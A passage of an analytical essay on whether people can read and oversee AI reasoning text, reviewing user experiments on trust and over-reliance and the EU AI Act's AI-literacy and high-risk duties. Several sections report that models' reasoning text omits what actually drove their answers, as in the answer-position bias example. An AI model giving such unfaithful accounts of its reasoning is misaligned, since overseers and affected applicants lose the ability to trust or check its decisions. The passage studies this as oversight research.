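The researchers conclude that the gap between readers and models is "not merely educational but architectural in nature." Their evidence is that no group did well, whatever its education or experience. But none of the participants had learned how to do this task, and they couldn't learn from the 50 questions because they did not find out whether their answers were right. A science degree doesn't teach anyone how a language model's sentences depend on each other, and most frequent AI users have never deleted a sentence from a model's reasoning to see what happens. The experiment shows that untrained people fail at the task, but it can't show whether training would help.

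Some of the results suggest that training might help. If all 80 people had been equally good at the task, their scores would have varied by chance with a standard deviation of at most about 6.4 points. The actual standard deviation was 8.6, so some people were probably better than others, although nothing the researchers recorded about them predicted who. The participants also scored below chance on Qwen's texts, which means their intuition misled them there, and just learning to distrust it could improve their results.

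The researchers are more likely to be right about cases such as "Okay, let's see." If a sentence's effect depends on details of the network that are unrelated to what the sentence means, a reader has no principle to learn. With practice, she might still notice that opening remarks often matter in one model's texts, but she would have to learn this again for the next model.

An inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Half of the participants would practise on 50 questions and see the correct answer after each, while the other half would practise without feedback. Both groups would then be tested on new problems, some with reasoning text from the model they had practised on and some with text from another model. About 50 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of five points. If practice helped only with the familiar model, it would be a form of onboarding to that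 model. If it helped with both, people could learn something general about reading such texts. No one seems to have published such an experiment, or any other attempt to train people to read reasoning text.

### Agreeing more and using one's own knowledge less

Most people who see reasoning text will read it without training, so its effect on their decisions matters now. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people play the part of a hiring manager. Each candidate had ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula hidden from participants determined who was worth hiring. Participants and the AI, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the same ten past decisions from which to work out the pattern.

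For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience, as the AI did. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit, which counted more than either of the other ratings. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating. Each time, participants made their own decision first, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. One group saw no reasoning, another saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third saw three.

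| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when people knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing more, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI more often, and the difference was larger when they had good grounds to overrule it. The length of the reasoning hardly mattered. Similarly, a loan officer might know that the system had not seen the new employment contract an applicant had just shown her, but a fluent argument for refusal could still lead her to give the contract too little weight.

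The smaller gain in accuracy is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because people who saw the reasoning started higher and had less room to improve. Chen and colleagues mention that the reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first phase, because the AI was then better than they were. If one group went from 70% to 88% and another from 72% to 88%, the second would show a smaller gain but end up making equally good decisions. The higher agreement in the second phase is more direct evidence that people used their own knowledge less.

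The researchers had also shortened the model's original reasoning and kept only lines of argument that ended in its recommendation. Unedited reasoning may contain doubts and abandoned ideas that would make a reader more careful. Commercial systems that show summaries probably remove many of these too, so the experiment may be close to what office workers see.

### Full text, summary or answer alone

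In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a model's reasoning to show users. They gave 559 Americans ten LSAT-style logic questions, with an AI chat alongside. Some people saw only the model's answer, some saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer, and some saw the full reasoning and then pressed a button for the answer. The models were right on five of the ten questions.

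| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Correct answers, of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate, of 10 | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The first two groups are easier to compare because both used GPT-5. A summary made people trust and enjoy the system more, but they solved no more questions. The people who saw the full reasoning did significantly worse than either group, but they used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 does not reveal its full reasoning. The researchers had chosen questions on which the two models did equally well, but participants could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked, and gpt-oss-20b may have given less helpful replies. The lower score could come from the long text, the model or both.

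The experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) avoided this problem by using a single model, DeepSeek-R1, for all the answers. The researchers gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and maths problems from an engineering entrance exam. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants, about 25 in each group, had to judge whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for judging well. The researchers tested full reasoning, summaries, and arguments that a second model had written afterwards, either only for the answer or both for and against it.

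| What people saw with the answer | Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.6% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 25.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 34.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 26.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 32.3% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

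Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust". In their results, it was highest when people saw no explanation, as they concede in a footnote. This contradicts their claim in the introduction that reasoning text significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. People who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers just as often as people who saw no explanation, and they rejected fewer right ones, so taken at face value, the text helped.

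The experiment had too few people to establish much in either direction. If we treat every judgement as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of full reasoning on over-reliance runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 14. For under-reliance, it runs from a fall of about 2 points to a fall of 28. The true intervals are wider because each person made several judgements. Arguments for and against the answer produced the lowest over-reliance, but that could easily be due to chance. The differences between summaries and full reasoning are also too small to show which is safer.

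The two experiments tested people in different situations, which may explain why they seem to disagree about full reasoning. Those who took the logic test could solve many questions themselves. Palod and colleagues chose problems that most participants could not solve, and asked people how familiar each problem was. When people said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged the answer correctly 46.7% of the time without any explanation and 58.9% of the time with the full reasoning. When they said they knew the solution, the figures were 80.0% and 63.6%. These subgroups are small, and a summary did no such harm to people who knew the solution. Still, the pattern matches the hiring experiment, in which reasoning text did the most damage when people had information the AI lacked. This is a problem for employers, who usually keep a person in the process mainly because she has information the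 system lacks.

### Feeling that one has understood

In the logic test, reasoning text did not help people judge their own performance, even though they could compare the model's steps with theirs. All three groups thought they had solved about eight of the ten questions, and within each group, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores. Fernandes and colleagues found that people who saw the full reasoning overestimated their scores the most, because they gave about the same estimate as the others but got fewer questions right.

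A questionnaire asked participants how much they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while working with the AI. Those who reported doing more of this tended to overestimate their scores more, though the correlation was weak (0.18). An employer who used such a questionnaire to judge whether a course had worked could easily be misled.

After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the full reasoning texts and 83.0% of the one-sided arguments. But a different model had written those arguments after DeepSeek-R1 produced its answers, so they could not show how DeepSeek-R1 reached them. People mistook a satisfying explanation for knowledge of the mechanism, as participants did with zippers and can openers in the earlier experiments on the illusion of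 explanatory depth.

When people found a full reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A muddled text may be a useful warning sign, perhaps because models write less clearly when their reasoning is going wrong. Polishing the text before showing it would remove that sign.

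### What a lesson could teach

In *Unreliable narrators*, an article for general readers, Alona Fyshe, who writes for the Canadian research institute Amii, concludes that reasoning text does not faithfully show how a model works and that people should not even rely on it to find out why a model performs badly. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes too far, because sentences inserted into the reasoning text can strongly affect a model's answer. As a lesson, it would also have the same weakness as other general warnings.

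A better lesson would separate two uses of the text. One is to treat it as an argument for the answer and check whether the argument holds. This check doesn't depend on whether the text is faithful. If a model writes that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32, the answer is wrong however the model reached it. But the reader needs to know the subject, and a valid argument can still start from a false fact or leave out something that only the reader knows.

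She can also treat the text as a record of what influenced the model, but careful reading cannot reveal an influence that the text omits. To find one, she has to change the input and run the model again. Suppose a colleague has added the note "looks like a refusal to me" to a loan application. The model recommends refusal, and its text mentions only income and debts. If she deletes the note and the recommendation changes to approval, she has found a cause that the text left out. She should run both versions a few times, since many models vary their answers even when the input stays the same.

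Fernandes and colleagues propose that systems should ask people for their own reasoning before showing the model's. About a fifth of those who saw the full text already formed their own answer first and then compared it with the model's. This may not fully solve the problem, because participants in the hiring experiment also decided first and the model's reasoning still swayed them. But they only had to choose whether to hire. Writing down a reason, such as "strong personality fit, which the AI can't see", might make it harder to forget when they read the model's argument. An experiment could ask half of the participants to write down a reason and compare how often each group gave up a correct decision.

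The bank could build some of these precautions into its software, which could remove colleagues' opinions before an application reaches the model, or run each application with and without them and flag any for which the recommendation changes. The loan officer would then not need to be taught about this influence. But the software would catch only the influences that someone had thought to test, and a model can respond to things that few people would suspect. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. Older models then often chose that position on new questions, and their reasoning text never mentioned it.

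## The European Union's duty to support AI literacy

A bank can help its loan officer handle a model's advice better by teaching her, changing its software or doing both. A bank in the European Union (EU) can't ignore teaching altogether. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has required organisations to take measures for their staff's AI literacy. In July 2026 the EU softened this duty and postponed a stricter set of rules for high-risk systems.

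### What Article 4 requires

The duty falls on providers and deployers. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the current law from the EU's official database EUR-Lex, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The bank is therefore a deployer, and the company that sells it the scoring system is a provider. Each has this duty toward its own staff and anyone else, such as a contractor, who works with the system on its behalf.

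The original article, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and adds that organisations do not have to guarantee a specific level for any individual. Under both versions, organisations must consider what their staff already know, where the system will be used and whom it will affect.

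The change may matter less than it appears to, because "to their best extent" never required a guarantee. An employer that already runs a reasonable course probably doesn't have to change it. However, the word "sufficient" gave authorities a reason to ask whether staff had learned enough. Now they can ask little more than whether the employer took measures that support learning. A text that takes four minutes to read might qualify, even if it doesn't improve anyone's decisions.

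The definition of AI literacy, in Article 3(56), stayed the same. It covers the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that people need to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to "gain awareness about the opportunities and risks of AI" and the harm it can cause. This definition does not include decision understanding, since a loan officer could know about these risks, and about what the AI Act requires of her bank, without being able to predict any of the AI system's scores.

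The AI Act's definition of AI literacy includes "affected persons", such as people who apply for a loan, but Article 4 does not oblige anyone to teach them. A better-trained loan officer may treat applicants more fairly, but her training will not help them challenge her decision. The European Policy Centre's *AI literacy is not a luxury* criticises the EU for underrating the public's need to understand AI. It points out that at least 20% of EU firms already use AI, while nearly half the population lacks basic digital skills.

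### How employers kept the duty

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed that it and the member states should foster AI literacy, a change that would have removed the duty from employers. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal describes the existing duty as "unspecified" and notes that deployers of high-risk systems would still have had to train their staff.

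The final regulation gives two reasons for a lighter duty. Organisations had told the EU that a strict obligation did not suit all of them, and data indicated that it burdened smaller firms in particular. Its explanation cites no evidence on whether Article 4 had made anyone better at working with AI.

Two data protection bodies objected in January 2026: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. They recommended keeping the duty on providers and deployers, and wrote that any new public duty should "complement, not replace" it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to legal commentary on Mondaq, Parliament also wanted to keep a duty on organisations, in proportion to what they do.

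Under the compromise, organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy, while the Commission and the member states must support them, especially smaller firms. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of member states' representatives must recommend common objectives. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the governments, approved the text on 29 June. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed the result as pragmatic. AI Campus is a German platform for AI courses, so it has an interest in employers having to train people.

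### The Commission's guidance

The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from May 2025, describes the minimum an organisation should do. Staff should learn in general what AI is, how it works, which systems the organisation uses, and what opportunities and dangers those systems bring. The organisation should also consider whether it develops AI or only uses it, and what employees need to know about the risks of each system. It should then fit its teaching to what employees already know and the work they do.

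A company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text, for example, has to tell them about specific risks such as hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. The Commission also warns that asking staff to read a system's instructions may not be enough. Someone with a degree in AI will normally count as AI-literate, but may still need to learn about the organisation's own systems or about legal and ethical questions.

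This guidance goes further than the legal definition because, like onboarding, it calls for some knowledge of the particular system. Organisations don't need a certificate, and the Commission confirms that they don't have to measure what employees know. They can just keep an internal record of the training.

The Commission wrote these answers before the amendment. *AI literacy*, newer guidance from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, keeps much the same approach. It suggests starting with the basics of data and AI, then covering the systems the organisation uses, and ending with lessons for particular roles. It also recommends regularly evaluating whether the training has met its goals. An employer could do this by measuring over-reliance and under-reliance before and after a course, though neither regulator prescribes such a test.

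The European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025) now has more than 40 examples of what companies and public bodies already do, which other employers can copy. The Commission checks that contributions are transparent and reliable but does not evaluate or endorse the practices, so employers can't learn from the repository whether a practice works. Copying one also doesn't prove that an organisation complies with Article 4.

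### Stricter rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act sets stricter requirements for AI systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. For these systems, the law divides duties between the company that designs the system and the employer that trains its users.

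| Article | Who must act | What the article requires | What this could mean for a recruiter whose software ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, with instructions on its accuracy and limitations | The instructions explain what a rank stands for and where the ranking is less reliable |
| 14 | Provider, which may leave some measures to the deployer | Enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output | The screen lets her open any application and move it up the list |
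| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Her employer teaches her the weaknesses and gives her time to act on them |

Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output, but it does not require an interpretable model. For a recruiter, interpreting the output could mean knowing that a score of 80 predicts good performance reviews and how often that prediction is right. This might be enough for her to use the score sensibly, but she still wouldn't know how the system calculated it. The Commission acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, and gives hiring as an example of where this makes unfairness hard to detect.

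Article 14 comes closer to addressing how a system reaches its decisions, since someone who knows a system's limitations can predict some of its failures. But a person could memorise those limitations without knowing what causes them. The article also treats automation bias as something to be aware of, though a person can know about the bias and still give in to it.

Article 26 also requires authority and support, which a course cannot provide. An employer that trains its recruiter thoroughly but questions her whenever she departs from the ranking would put her under the same pressure that the screeners in Allegheny County faced.

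### A recruiter with a ranking tool

An example shows how these duties depend on each other. Suppose 200 people apply for several similar jobs, and software picks the top 30 applications for the recruiter to read. Twenty applicants have taken a career break, and ten of them are suitable. The software underrates people who have taken career breaks and puts only two of the twenty in the top 30, both suitable. The other 18 are among the 170 applicants it didn't pick, and eight of them are suitable.

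The recruiter can't see this kind of mistake in a ranking because she never reads the applications that would reveal it. Suppose a general course teaches her that rankings can be wrong, and she has time to read 18 more applications. If she picks them at random from the 170, she will find, on average, fewer than one of the eight. If she knows about the problem with career breaks, she can read the 18 applications that matter and may find all eight.

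For that to happen, the provider has to discover and disclose the weakness, and the employer has to tell her about it and give her the time. Article 4 alone doesn't ensure any of this. A provider that has found the weakness could also correct the ranking, and then she wouldn't need a lesson about career breaks.

### What applies now and what has to wait

The rules in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The EDPB and EDPS had asked lawmakers to keep the delays as short as possible and to consider whether some duties,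 such as transparency, could start on time.

If a system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, they cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private employers have no such deadline. A company that buys ranking software in 2026 and keeps the same version could still be using it in 2031 with Article 4 as its only training duty under the AI Act.

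### Enforcement

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products follow EU rules, have been responsible for enforcing Article 4 since the beginning of August 2026. The amendment makes an exception for some large technology companies. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It supervises their use only within the provider's own group of companies, so if a bank buys a chatbot, the national authority still supervises the bank's use of it.

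The possible penalties differ too. Cabral (2025) points out that the AI Act's list of fines does not mention Article 4. The Commission answers that national authorities can still impose penalties under national law, which may vary by country. The amendment lets the AI Office fine the companies it supervises for breaking any rule that applies to them, including rules missing from the list. A company that makes a chatbot could therefore face an EU fine for neglecting its staff's AI literacy, while a bank that uses the chatbot would face only whatever penalties its own country has set.

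No authority seems to have announced a penalty under Article 4 by early October 2026, two months after enforcement began. Cases will probably follow accidents rather than inspections. The Commission expects penalties to be more likely when there is proof that poor training led to an incident, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, does not require regular checks in advance. The Bundesnetzagentur says a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if someone suffers harm. It therefore advises employers to record what they taught, for how long and to whom, although such records cannot prove that anyone learned from the training.

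The AI Act does not itself entitle people to compensation for poor training, so someone who suffers harm has to sue under national law. The rejected applicants with career breaks would find this difficult, since they would first have to learn that the software had ranked them too low.

### Can overseers do what the law expects?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that rules like Article 14 can work. He reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 journal article in which he also criticised the Wisconsin ruling. The policies rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do, such as noticing when a prediction is wrong. He argues that, as a result, the oversight fails to prevent harm, makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use, and lets agencies and suppliers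 avoid responsibility for that harm.

Green wants more than better courses. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, before the agency starts using it. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification. Green wrote about governments, but a recruiter in a private company has the same human limitations.

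The results from the physicians in Pakistan support his doubts, since their course did not stop ChatGPT's errors from lowering their scores. But Allegheny County's screeners often made up for risk scores that were too low, which suggests that he is too pessimistic about tasks in which people have information of their own. The law would fit this evidence better if it distinguished between overseers who have such information and overseers who see only the output.

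A defender of the AI Act can reply that training is only one of its safeguards. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, meet quality criteria for their data, have the system assessed before they sell it, and monitor it afterwards. If these measures remove most errors, the recruiter doesn't have to catch them all.

This reply is sound as long as nobody overestimates how many of the remaining errors the recruiter will catch. Suppose a ranking tool would treat 100 suitable applicants unfairly, and better design reduces that number to 40. If the recruiter catches half of the remaining errors, 20 applicants are still treated unfairly. If she catches only a tenth, 36 are. A provider that expects 20 may release a tool it would have withheld had it known the number was 36.

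Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not require anyone to measure this figure, but the Commission could encourage it in the guidelines it must write on the high-risk rules. The amendment added Article 26 to the articles those guidelines must cover. They could recommend that providers and employers test overseers on realistic cases with known errors before relying on them to catch such errors at work.
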